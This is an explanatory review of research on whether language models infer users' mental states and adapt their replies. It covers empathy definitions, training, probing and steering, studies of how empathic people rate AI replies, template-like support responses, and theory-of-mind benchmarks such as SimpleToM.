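# Do language models model their users' mental states and adapt their replies to them?

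## What would it mean for a chat model to model a user's mental state?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. People ask them for help with homework and computer code, and also write to them when they are panicked, grieving or lonely. The replies often sound kind, but that alone doesn't show that a model works out the writer's state of mind or that its reply depends on it. Researchers in psychology, language processing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) now test both directly.

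A user's mental state is what they feel, believe, want or need at a given moment. A chat model would model that state in the full sense if it inferred it from the conversation, represented it internally and replied differently because of it.

### One student, two messages

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a student, John, who writes to a professor for guidance, once when he is anxious and once when he is confident. In a slightly adapted version of this example, John has exam scores from three groups of pupils and wants to know which statistical test to use to find out whether the groups differ. In the anxious message, he says that he has been working for hours and nothing makes sense, apologises for asking, and wonders whether he belongs on the course. In the confident message, he says that he has tidied his data, has narrowed the choice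 to two tests and is looking forward to the result.

John has three groups, so in both cases he should start with an analysis of variance rather than a string of t-tests. A good teacher always tells him this but adapts the framing and tone to his state. The teacher gives John the answer straight away if he is in good spirits. If he is panicking, the teacher first tells him that most people get stuck here, then names the test and gives him one thing to do next. Harry and colleagues call a teacher who sends the same reply whatever the student's state "state-blind". They also apply the term to language models, having found that three models from 2024 gave much the same answers to users with very different psychological profiles.

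John's panic is a state, which varies with the situation. His conscientiousness, if he has it, is a trait, which stays stable across situations. Harry and colleagues take the distinction from latent state-trait theory, which treats any observed psychological profile as a sum:

profile of a person in a context = trait of the person + state in that context + measurement error

John's traits are the same in both messages, so a system with information only about his age, degree course and personality has no grounds for answering them differently.

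### Where the chain can break

A model goes through several steps to get from John's message to a fitting reply. It infers his state from cues in his text and represents that state internally. This representation influences which response strategy the model chooses (reassure first, ask a question, or answer at once), and the strategy determines the wording. The reply can still sound kind even if one of these steps fails.

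A user's message may contain no cues to their mental state. If John is panicking but types only a one-line question about t-tests, a cheerful reply that opens by praising the question will be wrong for him, even though the model didn't misread anything. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* that understanding between people also depends on the person conveying what they feel, so the observer is not the only source of error.

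A model can also have the cues and draw the wrong inference from them. For example, John mentions that he has been up all night, and the model assumes he is sad and consoles him when he is actually frightened of a deadline. Psychologists call the accuracy of such inferences empathic accuracy, and they measure it by comparing the observer's account with what the person reports having felt. As of 2022, Lahnala and colleagues had not seen anyone use this method in language processing. Researchers in that field mostly rely on labels from third parties, who may also misread John.

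A gap in the representation is harder to spot. A model may answer "panicked" when asked directly how John feels, but it may not represent his panic at all when he just asks his statistics question. A sympathetic opening line is not enough to show that it does, because sympathetic lines often follow distressed messages in the training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point that text prediction alone can produce language that reads as caring.

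Even if a model represents the user's mental state, it may still follow its usual plan and just add a line of sympathy to the eight-paragraph comparison of statistical tests it would have given anyone else. Even when the plan is right, the wording can be wrong. "Don't worry, this is really easy" is usually a friendly thing to say, but it can discourage a student who has just wondered whether he is too stupid for the subject.

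Adaptation is a change in the content, order, tone or strategy of a reply that the user's state causes and that suits that state. Both conditions are necessary. A model that reassured everybody would look well adapted to anyone who saw only its reply to the panicked message. Its reply to the confident John, who is puzzled to hear that his struggles are normal, would show that it reassures users regardless of their state.

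### Theory of mind and two kinds of empathy

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, feelings and intentions to others and to reason from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes it as a capacity to represent, reason about and respond to mental states. A language model can have some of these abilities without the others. Naming John's panic when asked is explicit theory of mind. Using it to predict that he will not finish a long reply is applied theory of mind. Responding to it by writing him a shorter reply is a separate ability.

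Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them during an interaction. They found that many open models predicted others well but adapted badly, even to partners that followed very simple rules.

"Empathy" is a less settled word, with 43 distinct definitions found by a review cited in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*. Psychologists commonly divide it into cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels or thinks, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this division in its tests of language models. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) instead defines cognitive empathy as representing someone's emotional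 state and affective empathy as generating an appropriate response to it. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) nearly reverses those definitions, calling recognition of the emotion affective and production of the appropriate response cognitive. It cites a review by Lahnala and colleagues for this, although that review describes cognitive empathy as inferring another person's mental state.

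Because papers define cognitive and affective empathy differently, two of them could report opposite results for the same behaviour. A model that detects John's panic and then answers him badly has good cognitive and poor affective empathy by Bollepally and colleagues' definitions, but poor cognitive and good affective empathy by Malik and colleagues'. Many papers don't describe empathy clearly enough for readers to notice the difference. Of the 48 that Lahnala and colleagues labelled, 28 gave no description of it, or only a vague or implicit one. From here on, cognitive empathy means understanding, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Adaptation means writing a reply that fits the person, which is separate from both.

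### How developers make a chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains how the model's neural network processes them. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "stuck" in John's message can come to reflect who is stuck. The network then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

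In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network existing text and adjust its internal parameters, or weights, to make the actual next token more probable. They don't explicitly train it to model anyone's feelings at this stage. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* gives a reason to expect that it will learn to do something like this anyway. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a network that keeps track of anger will predict text better. A network trained only to predict text can therefore also represent emotions. Experiments are needed to find out which emotions a given network represents, and whose.

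A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe. Developers first train the model on examples of requests with good answers. People then judge which replies to the same prompt are better, and developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a single score. Finally, the chat model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

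Lambert illustrates how preference training affects style with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the reaction normal and suggests a single practice run and then rest. Training pushes a model towards the warmer reply, but what the model learns depends on why people preferred it. If they preferred it because it suited someone in a panic, training can make the model better at suiting its replies to the user's state. If they just liked warmth, the model may become warm to everyone, including the confident John.

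### Looking inside

A user model is information about the user that a language model holds internally and that affects its replies. The language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, change from message to message. Since the weights contain nothing about how the user feels this evening, a model of the user's present state would have to be in the activations. A saved profile or a file of notes about the user is only more text to process, and it contributes to the user model to the extent that the network represents its contents internally and uses them in its replies.

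Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations and turns them into probabilities. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Probes trained on its activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

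This result does not yet prove that the network used a board. The activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe itself might have learned the rules and computed the position. Similarly, the chat model's activations will inevitably preserve some information about the words in which John doubts himself, and a probe could itself learn that people who write such words are in distress. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that this risk is greater with complex probes, which may reach higher accuracy by finding features that the network does not use.

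Researchers therefore compare a probe with a text baseline, a classifier that predicts the property from the wording alone. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a network's representation of a sentence contains, under a mild assumption, exactly as much information about a property as the sentence itself, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. So a probe that beats the baseline has found the same information in a more accessible form, which suggests that the network did some of the work of inferring the property. This evidence is weaker if the baseline is easy to beat, such as a classifier that only counts words.

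In steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and see whether the output changes. In the Othello network, they can change the activations that mark a square as black so that they mark it as white, and check whether the predicted moves fit the altered board. With John, they would shift the activations from panic towards calm without changing his words. If the reply then no longer reassured him, that would be good evidence that the representation of panic had caused the reassurance.

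*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for separating two classes in a model's activations need not be the best one for steering its behaviour. In Gemma, an open model from Google, the direction between the two classes' average activations hardly separated them, scoring 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy, high or low, therefore does not show whether the direction it reads has a causal role.

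### Two standards of evidence

A chat model meets the behavioural standard if its reply changes suitably when the user's state changes and the request stays the same. A change alone is not enough, since a stray exclamation mark can alter a reply, and a reply can change for the worse. The result must also hold when the user expresses the same state in different words. A panicked user can write in short, calm sentences, and a model that responds only to capital letters will miss the panic.

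The internal standard asks whether the network contains a representation of the state that causes the change. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state *R* to represent a feature *z*. Let *z* be John's panic:

1. *R* carries information about the panic. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*) is above zero, where *H* measures uncertainty: knowing whether John is panicking makes *R* less uncertain, and the reverse.
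2. The system can exploit that information, so that its behaviour towards a panicking user can depend on *R*.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour, which holds up under small changes in the circumstances.
4. *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The causal condition excludes information that a system carries but that doesn't guide behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Only the information about the streets guides anyone's walk, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman requires robust rather than successful behaviour, because a traveller who consistently holds the map upside down still has a map. By the same reasoning, a model that registers John's panic and reliably responds with jargon has a user model,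 but it has not adapted to him.

Neither standard requires that the model feel anything. A teacher can recognise a student's panic without sharing it, and Yetman notes that representations need not be conscious even in animals and people; a standard example is the cognitive map an animal uses to find its way. Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts that change what its model Claude does, but states that this leaves open whether Claude has any experience. Affective empathy, as psychologists define it, would require a shared feeling. The experiments on chat models can measure cognitive empathy and adaptation, which don't require one.

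## Why do AI replies read as empathic, and does that show they are adapted to the user?

Most experiments on AI empathy measure how empathic a reply seems to a reader, not cognitive empathy or adaptation to the user. Models do well on this measure, but a model could do well without taking the user into account.

### How readers rate the replies

In the usual experiment, researchers collect human and model replies to short accounts of people's troubles, then ask other people to rate the replies. A *Teaching* column in the APS Observer, the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, describes this as the most common design among the 23 studies that Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review in *AI-Generated Empathy*. Often the raters don't know who wrote which reply.

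In an early medical study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on a forum. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Physicians answering strangers on a forum are not a very demanding comparison. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) chose their human writers more carefully in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Across four experiments, 556 people read replies to descriptions of good and bad experiences. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion on a five-point scale, against 3.50 for replies by five people picked for their compassionate writing. In the comparison with trained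 crisis-line volunteers, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews that mostly favour AI replies over human ones. All 19 effect sizes that Ong and colleagues collected favour AI, as do 13 of the 15 studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). Ong and colleagues' pooled effect is moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply outscores a random human one about 65% of the time.

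The advantage shrinks, and can disappear, when readers know which replies came from an AI. In the crisis-line experiment, it fell from 0.83 points to 0.38. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own and rate how heard the reply made them feel. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that readers rated medical advice labelled "human" as more empathic than advice labelled "AI", by 0.27 standard deviations.

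An "AI" label does not always lower ratings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4 to 641 raters and then to another 500, labelling some texts correctly and others falsely. Raters preferred GPT-4's advice whatever the label. The "AI" label had no significant effect in the first experiment, but in the second it lowered ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy. The labels may not have made a strong impression on raters, because the study used only the most human-sounding texts from each source. In the first experiment, 288 of 931 participants were also excluded for failing a check on their instructions, which again suggests that the labels may not have registered strongly.

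In three experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a situation and chose whether to hear from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies higher. The difference in ratings was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, and about 0.2 when crisis responders and other selected writers had written them.

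So a rating depends partly on who readers think wrote the reply and partly on which humans the model is compared with. Blinding removes the effect of readers' beliefs about the author, and the models still get higher ratings, so something in the text itself must appeal to readers.

### Ten tactics and one template

To find out what that is, Gueorguieva and colleagues broke replies down into "tactics", the things a writer does for the person in trouble. They drew up a list from the psychological literature and revised it to ten tactics while coding real replies. The examples below are invented replies to the anxious John.

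| Tactic | How it might sound to John |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry tonight has been like this." |
| Validation (V) | "Most people get stuck here." |
| Paraphrasing (P) | "You've worked for hours and nothing makes sense." |
| Empowerment (E) | "You're going to get through this." |
| Reappraisal (R) | "One bad evening won't decide your degree." |
| Advice (A) | "Start with an analysis of variance." |
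| Information (I) | "It compares all three groups at once." |
| Self-disclosure | "I failed my first statistics exam." |
| Assistance | "Send me the file and I'll look." |
| Questioning | "Which part stopped making sense?" |

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts, as if to a close friend. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts after being told to act as a peer supporter and write an "appropriate and empathic" reply of 100 to 150 words. Human coders labelled phrases with letters for the tactics they served and merged immediate repeats, so each reply became a string of letters. A separate group of 500 blinded raters gave the human replies 3.71 out of 5 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. Length can't explain the models' higher ratings, since Llama's replies averaged 147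 words and the human ones 234.

The models' replies used about as many different tactics as people's replies did, but the models' tactics were nearly always the same from one reply to the next. Every GPT-4 Turbo reply included paraphrasing, and 96% included advice. None of the models' replies included self-disclosure, and between 1% and 11% included questions.

The order was predictable too. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe it with a regular expression, a formula for patterns in strings of characters:

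`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means the item occurs once or not at all. Square brackets allow any of the letters inside them, and a plus sign means one or more. The reply therefore may open with sympathy, then paraphrases and validates, may add more sympathy or encouragement, and then alternates between stretches of advice and stretches of reassurance. A shorter reply also fits if it ends after the first stretch of advice or any later stretch. "I'm so sorry. You've worked for hours, and most people get stuck here. Start with an analysis of variance, which compares all three groups at once. You're going to get through this" fits, with the sequence X P V A I E. If a friend began by asking John which part had stopped making sense, that reply would not fit.

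In the second study, the researchers used 1,000 new posts, newer versions of the three models, and the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. This time, a language model did the coding.

| Writers | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people with psychology degrees | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
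| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The second study matters more, because the researchers had fitted the template to the replies in the first. The template fit the new replies reasonably well, though it fit Qwen's least. The coding of order is somewhat noisy. Two coders' sequences for the same reply were about 10.6 tactics long and differed by 3.7 edits on average. The contrast with Reddit is also probably larger than it would be with other human writers, because about 68% of the commenters told a story of their own, which the template doesn't include and a chat model could not honestly do. The comparison is also between many people and one model at a time, and each person may have a different template of their own.

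Using a template doesn't by itself mean that the models ignore the user's mental state. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that the replies still differ across contexts, since a paraphrase depends on what the user wrote. The template also describes the order of moves, and a well-adapted reply can follow that order, as the good teacher's reply to the panicking John does. The same template would suit the confident John poorly, but this sample can't show whether the models would use it with someone like him, because everyone in it was seeking support.

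A failure to adjust is easier to see over a whole conversation, because what a person needs can change from one message to the next. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) labels the tactics in 1,719 model replies from 322 real emotional-support conversations and compares them with those in 315 replies by human supporters. When a model used a tactic in one reply, it used it again in the next with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for people. Some of this repetition is expected, since a tactic that occurs in most replies will often occur twice in a row. But the models' use of a tactic also depended much more strongly than people's on whether they had just used it. Users were less willing to come back when the model repeated itself more (a correlation of −0.29), although a conversation that is going badly might produce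 both. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all now several generations old.

### What people learn by practising on a model

People often lack the reliable formula for empathic replies that models may have. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called Lend an Ear, in which 968 people tried to comfort a language model playing someone with a problem at work or in the family. Each participant had three conversations, for a total of 33,938 messages. Another language model scored the participants on three things they should do (invite the person to say more, validate emotions, show understanding) and three they should avoid (unsolicited advice, talking about themselves, dismissing emotions).

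How empathic the participants considered themselves by nature explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the scores. After their conversations, 87% believed that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% that highly. To validate the scores, Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare pairs of conversations. When the scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. When they differed by ten points, the raters chose it 93% of the time.

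A caring person can evidently write a reply that doesn't look caring. If making a reply look caring is a skill that people can have or lack regardless of what they feel, then we can infer little about what produces a model's replies from how caring they look.

People pick up this skill quickly. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to no feedback, two short instructional videos, written feedback from an AI coach, or both the videos and the coach. The videos raised overall scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. Individual results were less impressive. Only 21.6% of those with the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, though just 2.9% of the control group did.

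The coached participants did not start writing like models. The opening of Gueorguieva and colleagues' template appeared in about one conversation in eight, and coaching did not make it more common. Kumar and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, act as supporters, and measured how far each message was from the most similar message in another conversation about the same problem. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the models averaged 0.18 to 0.20 and randomly chosen people averaged 0.44, so the similarity is not limited to the older models in the template study. The best-scoring tenth of people fell in between, at 0.35 to 0.38, so good human supporters resemble one another more than average ones do.

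In Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues instructed every simulated partner to behave as someone who wants to feel heard. Asking the partner to say more and holding back advice was therefore always the right response, so a participant who had learned to do that with everyone would score as well as one who could tell which partners needed it.

### Why a rating of one reply can't detect adaptation

Suppose that 80% of the people who write to a chat model need comfort first, like the panicking John, and 20% just want the answer, like the confident one. A model sends everybody the same warm reply. The first group would rate it 4.5 out of 5 and the second 2.5. A human writer always recognises which kind of person is writing and responds accordingly, but writes a bit clumsily and gets 3.7 from both. (All these numbers are invented.)

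| Writer | Needs comfort (80%) | Wants the answer (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warm reply | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Adapts, writes clumsily | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Adapts, writes well | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The state-blind model scores 0.4 points higher than the adaptive human, a gap similar to those in the real studies. An average rating reflects both how well a reply is written and how well it fits the user, so good writing can more than make up for a poor fit.

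More generally, if a share *p* of users has the common need, and the fixed reply scores *a* with them and *b* with the rest, its average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. A writer who scores *a* with everyone gains only (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) over it, which is 0.4 points here. With messages from a forum where 95% of people want comfort, the gain shrinks to 0.1. Most people who post to seek support probably want comfort, so collections of their posts are a poor place to look for the benefits of adaptation.

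Breaking the ratings down by need would reveal the 2.5 if the raters knew what each person needed, but third-party raters know only what is in the message. To judge whether a reply was adapted to the user, even a perfectly informed rater would need to see the same writer's reply to the confident John. Experiments that vary the user's state provide that second reply.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, object to single-turn ratings in psychological support on the further ground that the user's state is hidden and keeps changing. A series of replies that each look supportive can still drift away from what the person needs. Their alternative represents the user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions: being understood (cognitive), being comforted (affective) and being helped to act (proactive). The origin stands for a state in which nothing is lacking. A reply is a movement in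 this space, and its score is the part of the movement that points towards the origin:

Δ*E* = **v** · (−**P** / ‖**P**‖)

Here **P** is the user's current position and **v** is the effect of the reply. Suppose John starts at (−3, −4, 0), needing understanding and, even more, comfort. The direction he needs is then (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a purely comforting reply, (0, 2, 0), scores 1.6. Ten minutes later he is calm but still confused and unsure what to do, so he is at (−4, 0, −3) and the direction he needs is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The same reply now scores 0, but a rater who judged only how much comfort it offered would give it the same mark both times.

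Zhang and colleagues tested their measure by keeping a conversation and reply fixed and reversing some of the needs listed for the user. Their score fell in 72.5% of 251 such pairs, while a simpler baseline gave the same score before and after in 52.2%. They label this baseline a direct judgement by a language model in their results table, but describe it in the text as a measure of strength alone. These results are some evidence that a judge can overlook a mismatch unless the scoring method makes it consider the person's needs, but they are not strong evidence that the new measure is accurate. The users were simulated, the scoring system was given the reversed needs, and Zhang and colleagues had picked only replies that already scored well, which makes some decline likely by chance. The median fall was also small, at 0.17 points against a mean of 1.22.

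### Perhaps most people need the same thing

The template can still be defended as a sensible default, because people in distress mostly want to know that someone has understood them before they hear advice, and counsellors learn to reply in that way. The best human supporters in Lend an Ear also converge in how they reply, which suggests that some of the sameness comes from competence.

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Thornton (2026) suggests where such a default might come from by comparing AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd". In the classic example, which Thornton also recalls in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair in 1906. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the actual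 weight. A model trained on many attempts at consolation may likewise produce something near their average, without the clumsiness of any one of them. This would explain the high ratings even if the AI had no model of the user.

The defence is weakest where people need different replies. Averaging worked for Galton because the animal had one weight, but an average of the replies that the panicking John and the confident John need could be wrong for both. How good the template is therefore depends on how much people's needs differ, and third-party ratings contain very little information about that.

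An experiment could test this by recording what people want before they get a reply, and then having them rate it. Some would receive the standard reply, and others one the same model wrote to fit their stated need. If the template is what most people need, the tailored replies should score barely higher, and low ratings of the standard reply should be scattered among all kinds of users. If it merely suits the majority, the low ratings should cluster among people with less common needs, and tailoring should help them a lot. A third group could receive replies tailored to the *opposite* need. If their ratings were no lower, stated needs would hardly matter for how people experience a reply.

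## Can models work out a person's mental state and then use it?

Questions with a right answer can show, at least in part, whether a model understood the person it was answering, which ratings of its reply can't. Researchers have written thousands of these questions about characters in short stories. Models do very well when asked directly what a character knows or feels, but on some tests they do much worse when they have to use the same fact to predict what the character will do.

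### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody doesn't know something important. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the till. Every story comes with three questions, each with two possible answers:

1. Awareness: does Mary know about the mould? (No.)
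2. Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, and the questions about behaviour and judgment test applied theory of mind. All three answers depend on the fact that nobody can see into a closed can of Pringles. Mary therefore doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay, and nobody can blame her for paying. A model that answers "she doesn't know" and then "she will report the mould" has contradicted itself.

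The stories avoid words like "sees", "notices" and "thinks", which let models answer some older tests by matching words. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and restaurant kitchens. Four language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three annotators agreed were sound.

They first released the work in 2024. The later version, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026, covers 21 models, including these six (percentages correct):

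| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Guessing would score 50% on the judgment questions, but Llama-3.1-405B is wrong nine times out of ten, so something consistently pushes it to the wrong answer. The model probably judges Mary by what the story has told it, rather than by what she could know.

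GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows this happening. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o is asked whether the neighbour will offer to help, or keep away and call animal control. It reasons step by step that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, that the neighbour will care about safety, and that the neighbour will therefore call animal control. It never considers whether the neighbour knows about the snake.

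Three strong models still scored below 30% on every wording of the judgment question that Gu and colleagues tried. People did well on all three kinds of question for a sample of 50 stories.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and is no longer current. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested some newer, cheap models on 297 of the stories. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on behaviour and judgment together, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. Luna ran at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek ran with reasoning switched off, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

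It isn't clear how much reasoning before answering helps. The two best models in the table both do it, but so do GPT-5 and o1, and o1 scored only 58.8% on behaviour and 60.2% when set to reason harder. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, report that reasoning models do better when researchers alter the tasks. They attribute this to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that long reasoning tends to go with worse answers on such tasks, and that capping its length improves the answers. The snake story suggests how both findings could be true, since extra steps only help if one of them is about what the neighbour knows.

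### How big is the gap?

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference as a single number. For a model *M* and a benchmark *B* (a fixed set of test questions), let *E* be the explicit questions in *B* and *A* the applied ones:

gap(*M*, *B*) = accuracy(*M*, *E*) − accuracy(*M*, *A*)

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the awareness questions in SimpleToM correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgment questions. The two applied scores average about 27.5%, which is 71.9 percentage points below the awareness score. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing, even though the model was near-perfect at recognising mental states and very poor at applying them. The gap between recognition and application can also mislead, because it is zero for a model that is equally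 bad at both, so Saxena and colleagues report the accuracies beside it.

They also tested two more open models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, and used three more benchmarks. OpenToM has longer stories about characters who move each other's belongings. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes in which their beliefs and feelings change. Hi-ToM asks about nested beliefs, such as where Alice thinks Bob thinks an object is. Hi-ToM has no separate set of explicit questions, so the gap can't be measured on it.

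| Gap in percentage points | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 21.0 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | 8.5 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| DynToM | −7.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 |

Only SimpleToM produces a very large gap. On the other two benchmarks, the models got fewer than half of the explicit questions right, so there were few cases where they could recognize a mental state and then fail to apply it. "Applied" also means something different on those benchmarks. For example, one applied question in OpenToM is how full Amir thinks a basket is after he watches Diego take a scarf out of it. Answering it requires inference from what Amir knows, but not a prediction of what he will do.

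Even on SimpleToM, the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers put the questions. Three groups have tested Llama-3.1-8B:

| Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM | Awareness | Behaviour and judgment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 27.5 | 71.9 |
| Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| Chung and colleagues | 82.5 | 56.7 | 25.8 |

Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave each option, while the other two groups had it write an answer. Chung and colleagues also used a different prompt and only about a quarter of the stories. All three found a gap, but the largest is nearly three times the smallest, which makes any single figure for the gap hard to interpret.

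Everything built on SimpleToM has another problem, because the character never knows the hidden fact. The right answer to the awareness question is therefore always "no", and the right judgment is always "reasonable". A program that printed "no" every time would score 100% on awareness. Gu and colleagues chose such stories because, if Mary knew about the mould, a model could predict her behaviour from the facts alone, without considering her beliefs. That justifies including stories about ignorance, but not leaving out all the others. If the character knew the fact in half the stories, the same program would score 50%.

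Some small models seem to rely on fixed habits. OpenJev-0.6B, which Chung and colleagues also tested, scored 3.7% on awareness and 83.5% on behaviour and judgment. If its answers treat Mary as knowing, it can't have used her ignorance to predict what she will do. It more likely tends to say "yes" and to pick whatever people ordinarily do. By the same reasoning, some of Llama's 99.4% may come from a tendency to say "no".

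### What closes the gap

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its own answer to the awareness question. Researchers put that question and answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had already seen the same effect in larger models, where GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgment, Claude's score rose to 84.1% but GPT-4o's only to 42.2%.

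General advice helped much less. GPT-4o scored 47.3% on behaviour questions with a standing instruction to consider everybody's mental state, 62.8% when told to think step by step, and 87.4% when told to think about what each person is and isn't aware of. With that last instruction and the reminder together, three large models averaged between 94% and 97% across the three kinds of question.

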